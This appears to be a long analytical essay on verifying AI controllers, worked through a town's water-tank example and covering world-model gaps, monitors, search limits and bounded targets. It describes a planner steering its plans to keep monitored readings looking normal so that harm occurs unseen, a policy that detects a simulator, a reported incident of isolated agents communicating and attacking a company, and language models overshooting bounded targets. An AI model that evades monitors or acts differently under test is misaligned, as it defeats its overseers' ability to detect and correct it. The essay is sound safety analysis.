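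Developers could instead build the policy from the specification so that it is correct by design. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, explains that this is impractical in open-ended settings because it requires an explicit, finite model of the environment and an exhaustive exploration of its states. He also criticizes training a policy first and verifying it afterwards, because the policy may have to keep changing as its goals and surroundings do. He proposes that agents verify and correct their world models as they learn, but this is a research agenda, and he acknowledges that existing methods for verification during learning make strong assumptions or don't scale to large domains.

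The town's engineers could probably produce a proof about a small pumping network with a simple model of the tank, but they could not do so for a large language model that plans the pumping. If the town wanted to use such a planner, they would do better to verify a filter around it, as in the tank example, than to examine the planner itself.

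## When the world model leaves something out

The filter around the tank controller uses the world model to predict how each proposed change would affect the level. If the model is wrong, the filter can approve a change that is predicted to lower the level but actually raises it.

The case for ignoring a controller's mechanism has the same weakness, because it covers only what the world model represents. A real controller can receive observations the model never generates. Its computation can have effects the model omits, and its actions can have consequences after the verified period ends. In any of these situations, two policies with the same certificate can produce different results because they work differently.

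### A valve wired backwards

In the tank model, a change of u moves the level from x to x + u. Suppose an electrician swaps two wires during a repair, so that a valve opens when it should close. The next level is now x − u.

The stored rule sets u to −x/2 when the level is within 2 cm of the target. With the wires swapped, the next level is x + x/2 = 1.5x, so every correction increases the error by 50%. Beyond 2 cm, the rule makes the largest permitted change, which moves the level another centimetre away from the target at each step.

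Now suppose that the solver also estimates how the tank responds, by comparing its last change with the movement that followed. If b is the estimated response, the solver minimizes (x + bu)² + u². When b is 1, the best change is −x/2, as before. When b is −1, the best change is x/2, and the next level is x − x/2, or 0.5x. If the level starts 1 cm too high, both controllers make the same mistake at the first step, since neither has had any sign of the fault:

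| Step | Level with stored rule (cm) | Level with re-estimating solver (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.19 |

In the model, the level always moves by exactly u, so the solver always estimates b as 1. The two controllers therefore always act alike and get the same certificate. No model in M generates a history in which the level rises by 0.5 after u = −0.5, so the proof doesn't constrain what either controller does after such a history.

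The solver recovers because it re-estimates the response. If it kept assuming x + u, it would fail exactly as the stored rule does. A controller using the formula u = −bx/(1 + b²), with an adjustable response b, would recover without any search, but somebody has to derive that formula in advance for this one kind of fault. A planner that can update its model of the tank and search for a new plan may also cope with faults that nobody listed, so it can remain competent where the proof no longer applies.

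Whether this is good depends on the planner's objective. Suppose the filter surrounds an optimizer that tries to raise the level as high as possible. In the model, the filter keeps the level at or below 5 cm. After the repair, the optimizer detects the reversed response and proposes a change of −1 when the level is 4 cm. The filter predicts a fall to 3 cm and approves the change, but the level rises to 5 cm. Repeating the change raises it to 6 cm and then 7 cm. The filter then blocks every change, because the model predicts a level above 5 cm for all of them. The tank stays at 7 cm, and even a solver with the right objective could no longer lower it. More search doesn't correct a wrong objective, and Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, expect more search to be of limited use wherever the conditions for a valid action are unsettled.

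A policy can also behave differently when it sees an observation that the world model never generates. If the model generates chlorine readings with one decimal place and the real sensor reports three, about 99% of real readings fall outside the proof. A policy could act perfectly on the modelled readings and dangerously on the rest, and still be certified. A proof over all inputs protects against deception only if those inputs include the real ones. Modellers can fix this particular gap by allowing every reading within a range.

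### Late answers and leaky hardware

The tank model contains no computer, so it treats every change as immediate. A lookup takes microseconds, but a solver that ranks thousands of plans may finish late. Suppose each of the solver's changes responds to the level one step earlier. If the level has been 1 cm above its target for a step, it then moves to 0.5, 0 and −0.25 cm. The last step takes it further from the target, which the proof had ruled out. Under the stored rule, the level would have moved to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 cm. The two controllers calculate the same change from the same reading and differ only in running time.

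Engineers can add a deadline to the model fairly easily, but other effects of computation are harder to foresee. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected to proofs that treat a network's numbers as real numbers, because computers store them only approximately. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 ten times in ordinary floating-point arithmetic gets slightly less than 1, so a rule that acts when the total reaches 1 will act a step late. Hatfield-Dodds called the conclusions of such proofs completely irrelevant. That is too strong for the tank, where rounding moves the level by far less than a millimetre, but it's a serious objection wherever a tiny difference can change a decision.

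The hardware can also fail in ways that a model of the software leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. In a model of the program, reading memory changes nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a remedy that starts with simple devices such as sensors, memory chips and processors. Each device would come with a proof based on physics and a protocol guaranteed to reveal tampering, and larger systems would build on these devices.

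Developers may also be mistaken about which systems can reach each other. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and then attacked the company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator. Any proof that assumed the agents were isolated would have had a false premise, though the incident did not involve a verified controller.

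### Day 34

Suppose the score J covers thirty days, as the town's specification does, and the utility owns a well near the tank that is cheaper to pump from than the river. The well holds 100 million litres, and rain adds 2 million a day. A policy that takes 5 million a day lowers the well by 3 million a day, leaves 10 million after thirty days and empties it on day 34. In a thirty-day model, this policy saves electricity and does not breach the specification.

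A thorough search for the cheapest thirty-day plan will find one that drains the well. A stored rule copied from the town's operators probably won't drain it, because the operators still have to supply the town on day 34. A planner that counted a whole year's costs would also leave the well alone. The outcome depends on the policy's time horizon and objective, which the certificate doesn't record.

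Dalrymple and colleagues' rule that the model must include every relevant effect doesn't help, because nothing that happens on day 34 is relevant to a thirty-day specification. They also suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. But by then the well would be nearly empty, and there might be no policy that passes from that starting point.

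The town could require the well to be as full on day 30 as it was on day 1. More generally, engineers could require each period to end in a state from which some verified policy can manage the next period. Both conditions work only for quantities in the model. If the model treats the well as bottomless, every final state looks acceptable.

### A guarantee that shrinks with every step

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for an imperfect model. Let ε now be the model's error rate, instead of the town's limit on breaches. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a policy provably satisfies a specification over n steps in the model. They conclude that the policy will satisfy the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

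(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is the chance that the model is right at every step, in which case the proof applies. The estimate counts every other case as a failure.

With ε = 0.0001, the guarantee is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. The water controller makes 2,880 decisions in thirty days, so its guarantee for that period is 75%. To keep the guarantee at 99%, the model could be wrong at most about 3.5 times in a million steps.

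The multiplication assumes that the chance of an error is at most ε whatever happened in earlier steps. If we know only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors might be spread so that no run contains more than one. The guarantee is then 1 − nε, which is still 90% over 1,000 steps but zero over 10,000. The estimate is pessimistic in another respect, because most errors do no harm. For example, the town still gets its water if the model puts the tank level a millimetre too high.

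Dalrymple and colleagues don't specify whether ε has to hold for every policy, and the estimate depends heavily on this. Suppose the engineers compare the model with ten years of records and find that it was wrong whenever two pumps ran at full speed together, which happened at one step in 10,000, and right otherwise. A policy that runs the pumps as the operators did will encounter the error at the same rate. A policy that runs both at full speed a hundred times as often has an error rate of 1%, so its guarantee over 1,000 steps falls from 90% to 0.004%, and the guarantee is zero for a policy that runs them that way at every step.

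The estimate holds under any amount of steering if ε limits the error in every situation that any policy can reach. Operating records can't establish that limit because they contain only situations the operators got into. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, and say developers should assume it will.

A policy can steer towards errors in its world model without detecting them or having a harmful objective. If the model underestimates the electricity that two pumps use at full speed, a planner that ranks plans by predicted cost will favour plans that run them that way, because the predicted cost of those plans is too low.

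### When a search picks the harmful plan

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans that satisfy the specification in the model is harmful in reality. A controller that picks a plan at random has a 0.01% chance of causing harm. If it generates 10,000 independent candidates instead, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

However, the controller carries out only the plan with the best predicted score. How often that plan is harmful depends on how the harmful plans rank:

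| Predicted scores of harmful plans | Chance that the best of 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|
| Spread like those of other plans | 0.01% |
| Spread evenly through the top 1% | about 1% |
| Higher than those of all harmless plans | 63% |

In the first row, search adds no danger. A plan might start a pump while a mechanic has a hand in it, but this is unrelated to the price of electricity, so a search for cheap plans doesn't favour it. The last row applies when the harm and the high score have the same cause. For example, a plan might be cheap because it leaves water standing in the mains overnight, and the model omits the bacteria that grow there. If no safe plan can match that saving, the search will pick the harmful plan whenever it finds one.

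Policy D simulates 5,000 plans every 15 minutes. In the worst case, it has a 39% chance of carrying out a harmful plan at each decision and an 86% chance of doing so within the first hour. These figures assume that the candidates are independent, but real pumping plans resemble one another. Thousands of them may share a flaw or none may have it, so the policy is less likely to encounter any harmful plans, though the average number of harmful plans stays the same.

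### Wider sets of models

Modellers can respond by making the world model more conservative, so that it covers every behaviour they can't rule out. Dalrymple and colleagues favour this approach for modelling people because they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and intelligible.

The tank's modellers could allow for a reversed valve. Suppose the specification says that if the level starts within 4 cm of the target, it must stay within 5 cm of it.

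| Possible responses in the model | Stored rule | Re-estimating solver | No changes at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always x + u | passes | passes | passes |
| x + u or x − u, fixed from the start | fails | passes | passes |
| x + u or x − u, able to switch at any step | fails | fails | passes |

With the middle set of models, the two controllers behave differently on at least one history that the proof covers, so the verifier can tell them apart by behaviour alone. With the widest set, the solver's estimate can be out of date at every step, and of the three controllers only the one that does nothing passes verification. That controller would fail the performance bar, so the town would have no controller.

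The verifier judges each policy by the worst result any model predicts, so one model that predicts the harm is enough to reject a harmful policy, as the 2022 plan intended. The method fails when all the models share an error. If a thousand models disagree about rainfall and demand but all assume the well can't run dry, none of them will reject a policy for draining it. A proposer that searches hard for high-scoring policies will tend to find shared errors like this one, because they are the only errors that no model in the set penalizes.

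Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a way to restrict steering. When a theory is known to be accurate only in a certain range, the specification can require the system to stay within it. The town could forbid any combination of pump speeds and pressures that the engineers haven't tested, and a policy that ran both pumps at full speed would then fail verification. This deals with gaps the engineers know about, but it wouldn't prevent the failure caused by the swapped wires, since the pump speeds and pressures could all be within their tested ranges when the valve moved the wrong way.

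### Monitors and backups

Another reply is to accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and try to catch the error quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring an AI system while it runs and disabling it if the world model shows signs of being inaccurate. Nobody can safely disable the controller of a moving car, so they also want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their self-driving example, the backup satisfies a smaller specification, and its proof relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

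A monitor for the tank could compare each new level with the model's prediction. At the first step after the repair, the model predicts 0.5 cm and the sensor reads 1.5 cm. The monitor hands control to a backup that makes no changes, and the level stays at 1.5 cm. Under the stored rule, the level would have passed 5 cm four steps later. The backup works because it doesn't depend on which way the valve moves. If it used the stored rule to return the level to its target, it would also fail because of the swapped wires.

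A monitor can detect an error only in something it measures, so one that reads the tank level won't reveal that the river is running dry. A monitor also needs an alarm threshold. With 2,880 readings in thirty days, a false alarm on one reading in a thousand would disable the controller about three times a month. Engineers would probably loosen the threshold, and a slow drift could then go unnoticed. Some mistakes are also irreversible. A backup can stop a chlorine overdose, but it can't undo the harm to people who have already drunk the water.

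How well the monitor works also depends on how the controller chooses actions. A stored rule either triggers the monitor or doesn't, but a planner that can achieve more of its objective by staying in control has a reason to choose plans that keep the monitored readings close to their predicted values. If its objective is harmful, the harm will tend to occur where there are no sensors. A proof could rule this out only with a model that includes those unmonitored places, but the monitor was there to compensate for gaps in the model.

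### Whether anyone can build an adequate model

Some critics think the whole approach requires too much of the world model. Hatfield-Dodds argued that it moves the safety problem rather than solving it, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather developers spent the time listing threats directly and asking why each would or wouldn't occur. His main example was a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to verify that their products are safe for humans. He thought this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. He still wanted formal verification to be part of a broader portfolio.

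Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and they see an advantage in writing these down. A list of threats also relies on assumptions, and it is no easier to tell whether the list is complete than whether a world model is. This is a good reply to someone who prefers another method, but it doesn't show that the guarantee will be strong enough to be worth having.

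They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, it must be possible to build an accurate enough model of it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI's own model may be better than any its developers can write down and check. A plan can also succeed reliably and still have side effects that neither model includes.

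Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical. One of his arguments is that even simplified forms of a system's verification of its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But NP-completeness describes the hardest cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet tools now solve the whole collision-avoidance test. Engineers can often design a system so that its proof is one of the easier cases, but they have much less control over the world that the model has to describe.

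The two sides agree most about systems whose surroundings engineers know or can control. Dalrymple and colleagues point to aircraft controllers, for which people have written adequate models by hand, and the waterworks' pipes and pumps are similar. They concede that writing models by hand may be impossible for systems that deal directly with people, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, where a machine would have to learn the model from data. They add that many learning methods tend to make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Bayesian inference over many possible theories would in principle avoid this, but exact calculation is usually infeasible, so they hope approximations will work. The town's river is a sensitive ecosystem, and because the specification leaves it out, the modellers have had no reason to describe it well.

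## Ways to limit the search itself

A controller that searches can stay competent in situations its world model leaves out, whether its objective is good or bad. Engineers who can't complete the model may therefore try to limit the search. The simplest way is to accept only kinds of policy that can't contain a search.

### Tables, trees and caps

A lookup table finds the row for the current readings and returns the action stored there. A decision tree runs a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the tank is more than half full, and each series of results leads to a fixed action. A tree that runs ten checks per decision makes ten comparisons, far too few to simulate a day of pumping.

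These forms also let the engineers see what the controller will do outside the world model, because the engineers can follow the tree for any readings, including those the model never generates. The action may still do harm, as the stored rule did after the electrician swapped the wires, but the controller won't make a new plan to get around an obstacle.

The price is a loss of precision. In the tank problem, where the best change is −x/2, a tree can divide the levels within 2 cm of the target into equal bands and make one fixed change in each. The table shows how much its average cost for a single step exceeds the optimizer's:

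| Questions | Bands | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.4% |

A tree with one input soon comes close to the optimum. If the right action depends on all 96 tank-level readings from the past day, dividing each reading into eight bands gives about 5 × 10^86 combinations. A tree of manageable size would have to ignore most of those readings and might then miss the performance bar.

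A table or tree limits the search the controller performs, but not the search that produced the table or tree. An optimizer can fill in a table before deployment, as in explicit model predictive control. If the optimizer searched for the cheapest thirty-day plan, a controller that follows the table will drain the well just as a planner would.

Engineers can also allow some search but cap the memory and computation it uses. Suppose a controller chooses among ten pump settings every quarter of an hour and checks every possible sequence. If it can check at most a million sequences, it can look six decisions ahead, or an hour and a half. But good planning algorithms don't check every sequence, so a cap on their computation doesn't limit how good their plans are.

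A controller with memory can also spread one search over many decisions. It makes 96 decisions a day, so in a day it could do 96 times as much work on one search as the cap on each decision seems to allow. The Sokoban network did something similar when it walked in circles while its plan improved. A cap on computation therefore also needs a cap on memory, and the controller must have no access to other computers.

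### Readable policies from networks

Developers can train a network without these restrictions and then replace it with a simpler model. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that had learned simple control tasks and games. They proved that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong, and reported that their trees performed as well as the networks. Such a proof covers only the tree, so the town would have to deploy the tree instead of the network.

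As an alternative to their own approach, Dalrymple and colleagues discuss using automated interpretability tools to extract a readable policy from a network and proving that policy safe directly, without a separate world model. They think this may be easier where a good world model is unavailable. But they suspect that a policy is often harder to make readable than a world model, because it may be more complex. For example, the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well, and Euclid's axioms are simpler than a program that proves theorems from them well. They write that it is "ultimately an empirical question" which is easier in a given domain.

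A performance bar weakens this objection. Their examples compare the rules of a domain with a policy that performs well in it, but a policy that only has to beat a beginner at chess could be quite short. For the waterworks, "fill the tank at night" is much simpler than a model of the pipes and water use.

The engineers still need a model of the system after reading the policy. They can see from a tree that the chlorine dose never exceeds a limit, because the dose is an output. But to show that the tank never runs dry, they need to know how the water level responds to the tree's outputs.

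### A solver with a written specification

If no table or tree reaches the bar, the engineers can write the planner themselves, so that its objective and the amount of computation it does are known. Cohen, Feron and Garoche (2020) showed how to do this for a small controller in *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control*. The user writes a text file that states the objective, the limits on each variable, the system's equations and the number of steps to look ahead. A program turns the file into C code annotated with what each part must do, and separate software checks the code against the annotations.

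The proof establishes that the solver always returns a plan that obeys the limits and costs at most η more than the best one, within a fixed number of iterations. It works because the problem is convex, which means that a plan no small change can improve is the best plan overall. The solver uses the ellipsoid method:

1. Start with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of possible plans, that contains every permitted plan.
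2. Test the plan at its centre. Depending on the result, the slope of a violated limit or of the cost shows which half of the ellipsoid cannot contain the best plan.
3. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the other half, and repeat.

Each new ellipsoid is smaller than the last by at least a known factor, so the number of iterations needed is

N = 2n(n + 1) × ln( RV / (rη) )

Here n is the number of variables, R is the radius of a ball that contains every permitted plan, and r is the radius of a ball that fits inside the set of permitted plans. V is the largest difference in cost between any two permitted plans.

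Cohen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a laboratory helicopter that had to land without hitting the ground on the way. The controller planned over six states half a second apart. With R = 322, r = 8.06, V = 162 and η = 0.25, the solver needs 5,528 iterations, which matches the formula for 16 variables. Because rounding errors could make an ellipsoid miss the best plan, the researchers enlarged each ellipsoid by about 0.07%. This raised the number of iterations to 6,817, which took about 0.2 seconds on an ordinary processor.

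The formula also shows that making the tolerance a hundred times as large would save less than half the search. If the controller accepted plans up to 25 worse than the best, instead of 0.25, it would still need 3,023 of the original 5,528 iterations.

A solver of this kind has a limit on search effort, which a proof about behaviour doesn't provide. Its text file also records the objective and the horizon. An inspector who saw that a pumping controller planned exactly thirty days ahead could ask what would happen to the well after that.

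The ellipsoid method is much slower than the interior-point methods that most current solvers use. *Experiments in Verification of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2018) had already generated and verified an interior-point solver for linear problems, but Cohen and colleagues chose the ellipsoid method because they considered it very hard to guarantee the numerical accuracy of interior-point methods. Their method also excludes many useful controllers because it requires the problem to be convex. For example, a pump that is either on or off makes the problem non-convex, since "half on" is not a permitted setting.

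The proof has gaps. Cohen and colleagues verified the solver but did not examine whether the whole controller meets its control requirements, and they analysed rounding errors by hand. To calculate the iteration count, they also assumed that the vector of starting angles and speeds has a length of at most 27. The simulated landing starts at 25 degrees in one direction and 15 in another, which gives a length of about 29. If the software measures angles in degrees, as the limits in the text file suggest, their example starts slightly outside the range that the proof covers.

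Even a complete proof would show only that the controller optimizes its stated objective almost perfectly within a known number of iterations. If that objective leaves out the river, the solver will find the permitted plan that best meets the objective, even if that plan drains the river.

### Tests for a hidden optimizer

When a proposer supplies a finished network, the engineers have no such text file and would need a test that reveals whether the network searches. No test can be perfect for arbitrary programs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no program can decide for every other program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

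Search is a property of a program's mechanism, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but a similar argument does. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, calls a separate search routine. A test that could always tell whether the new program calls that routine could also tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no test can do the latter for every program.

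This result does not apply to a network with a fixed number of layers, because such a network always finishes running. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, since computers store numbers with limited precision. In principle, engineers could run it on every input and record each internal step. They could do this for the 48 million combinations in the water controller's table, but not for the 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. An AI agent that can write itself unlimited notes is closer to an arbitrary program.

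But the engineers don't need a perfect test, because they can reject every policy for which the test is inconclusive, as they already do when the verifier runs out of time. A more serious difficulty is deciding what the test should detect.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues require an explicitly represented objective. The Sokoban network seems to have no objective represented that clearly, since it favours whichever route connects first, yet Taufeeque and colleagues count it as a mesa-optimizer. A definition based on behaviour alone easily becomes too broad, because any policy maximizes the function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.

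*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition, because if someone converted the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. The same distinction applies to a trained network, which may be unable to adapt even though training in a different environment would have produced a different network.

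The tank with the swapped wires is a test of this kind:

| Controller | Searches | Adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored rule | no | no |
| Solver that always assumes x + u | yes | no |
| Formula with an adjustable response | no | yes |
| Re-estimating solver | yes | yes |

It gives the wrong answer for two of the four when used as a test for search. But adaptation may be more useful to test for than search, because a controller that adapts can keep pursuing its objective after the world model has failed. The engineers can test for adaptation by swapping the wires in a simulator. Their results will cover only the changes they think of, and a policy that detects the simulator may behave differently there.

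In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. They measure how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a controller has four settings, one best for the goal and the others equally bad. If it always picks the best setting, it scores 2 bits, the maximum for four options. If it picks the best 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, it scores about 0.64 bits. The score depends on behaviour, so a solver and a stored rule that always act alike get the same score.

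The remaining option is to inspect the network's internal activity directly. Suppose a check detects 80% of policies that search and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In the earlier example with a high bar, 90 searchers and 45 other policies passed. The check would leave 18 searchers and about 43 others, so the searchers' share would fall from 67% to 30%. At the low bar, their share would fall from 15% to about 4%.

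Even an imperfect check could therefore help a great deal, and it would reject few good candidates. But nobody can measure its detection rate without networks that are known to search, and researchers know of very few. If the engineers also trained the proposer to pass the check, it might learn to produce networks that search but that the check misses.

### A target with an upper limit

Another approach changes what the controller aims for by requiring a policy to score at least τ and at most some upper limit. This excludes the best verified policy, π*, only if J(π*) is above the limit. In the waterworks table, the best verified policy saves 11%, so an interval from 5% to 8% excludes it, but an interval from 5% to 12% does not. The engineers therefore need to know roughly what the best policy can achieve, because if they set the limit too high, the interval works exactly like an ordinary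 bar.

They may also be tempted to make the interval very narrow. Suppose the proposer's verified candidates save anything from 0% to 12%, evenly spread:

| Requirement | Share of candidates accepted |
|---|---|
| At least 5% | 58% |
| Between 5% and 8% | 25% |
| Between 6.49% and 6.51% | 0.17% |
| At least 11.98% | 0.17% |

The narrow interval around 6.5% is as selective as a bar just below the maximum, so it limits the risk of a bad policy just as weakly. The limit, p/α, is 600 times the share of bad policies among the candidates.

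A policy can also search hard to hit the interval. It could simulate five thousand pumping plans and carry out the one whose predicted savings are closest to 6.5%. It would then be maximizing closeness to the target, so the interval would limit the savings it aims for but not its search.

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and colleagues work on agents built around such targets, which they call *aspirations*. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tracks several quantities and keeps their expected totals within a given set. In one example, the agent should buy ten oranges or apples in total for at most €1 each. The agent never combines the quantities into one score, so the user builds any trade-offs into the set.

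In a simplified example with one quantity, the agent should save an expected 12 units of electricity over two nights, and each night it can choose a schedule that saves 0, 5 or 10. On the first night it picks the schedule that saves 5. This leaves a target of 7, which is within reach because the expected saving for one night can be anything from 0 to 10. On the second night it picks 5 with 60% probability and 10 with 40% probability, for an expected 7. At each step the agent chooses only among actions and probabilities that keep the remaining target within reach.

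Dima and colleagues prove that this method meets any feasible target if the world model is correct, has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier state. The guarantee applies only to averages, so this agent, like Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer, could still mix extremes. In the shopping example, it could toss a coin between buying no fruit and buying twenty pieces.

An aspiration usually permits many policies, which lets Dima and colleagues add safety criteria that steer the agent towards more conservative behaviour. They describe these criteria as heuristic, so the guarantee about expected totals doesn't extend to them.

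The agent still has to compute a lot before it acts, because it calculates the results of several reference policies to find out which totals are feasible. With one quantity, the full range runs from the lowest total any policy can produce to the highest. The agent can work with a smaller range that includes its target, but to know the whole range it must find a maximizing policy that it does not intend to follow.

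The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of combinations of state, action and next state. For the water controller, 500,000 combinations of readings at each of 2,880 steps give 1.44 billion states. With ten pump settings and five possible results for each, there are 72 billion combinations to calculate. That is large but feasible for a waterworks, but an agent that acts in the whole town would have far too many combinations for this method.

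### Language models with bounded targets

Dima and colleagues build the target into the algorithm, whereas users of language models usually just describe it in the instructions. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would respect a bounded target described this way. Each model ran ten times on each task, for 100 steps per run.

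In one task, the model had to keep a level near its target by choosing how much to consume at each step, while random changes moved the level. The model gained one point for every unit it consumed. Whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. The simulation reported gains and losses separately and showed the model the full history of the run. Both models mostly kept the level close to its target.

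A second version of the task had two independent levels. Both models sometimes drove one level far beyond its target, often after many steps of sensible behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption for one level by five units at a time. By step 99 it consumed 325 units in a single step, and the run ended with the level 10,978 above the target. At that point it was gaining 325 points for consumption and losing about 110,000 for the excess.

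Both models could also fix on one objective when neither objective had an upper limit. In this task they divided up to ten units per step between two totals. Rewards shrank as each total grew, and imbalance carried a penalty. In one run Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a balanced split, then gave all ten units to the same total from step 11 to the end. A hint in the instructions that balance was necessary improved the results but did not prevent every failure.

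Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimizer, but make no claim about the mechanism behind them. They suggest, among other explanations, that a model starts to continue the pattern of its own earlier answers, which fits a sequence such as 310, 315, 320, 325 well. A competent search for reward would have stopped consuming long before, so the run is poor evidence of an optimizer inside the model. They report no overall failure rates, and newer models may do better.

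The experiment shows that a policy can move far from a bounded target without optimizing anything effectively. An instruction to stay near 100 sets a bounded target but doesn't force the model to keep to it. A verifier whose world model included two levels, and which required each level to stay within 10 of its target, would have rejected GPT-4o mini's policy regardless of how the policy worked internally.

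### Fixed periods of deployment

Time limits can be applied to any controller, even one nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a shorter time limit makes verification easier, because the proof has to cover fewer steps. They also suggest AI hardware with a provable time limit, which would stop a controller when its time ran out, whatever it had computed.

Shortening the period strengthens the guarantee less than it seems to. At the earlier error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the guarantee is 75% for thirty days and 99% for a single day, or 96 steps. But over thirty consecutive one-day periods, it falls back to 75% if nothing else changes. Any improvement has to come from what the engineers do between periods, such as comparing the model with the day's readings and correcting it before they verify the controller again.

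Restarts can also limit search that builds up over time. At 5,000 plans per decision, policy D examines 480,000 plans in a day and 14.4 million in thirty days. If the engineers erase its memory every night, it can't carry a search over from one day to the next, but it also loses everything it has learned. A controller that had discovered the swapped wires would have to rediscover them every morning, and would make the same first mistake again.

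Short periods also create more endings. A planner that counts only today's electricity can lower that cost by leaving the tank nearly empty at midnight, because refilling it would cost money today and help only tomorrow. One-day periods create this incentive thirty times a month, so the engineers would need a condition on the final state of every period, as with the well.

They should also be careful about how often they draw a new policy from the proposer. If each draw has a 1% chance of being bad, drawing a new policy every month gives about an 11% chance of at least one bad policy in a year. Verifying the same policy again each month keeps the chance at 1%, because they draw only once.

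A timer on the controller's hardware stops only the controller. Any program it has instructed to trade electricity will keep running unless the engineers have put that program under the same time limit.
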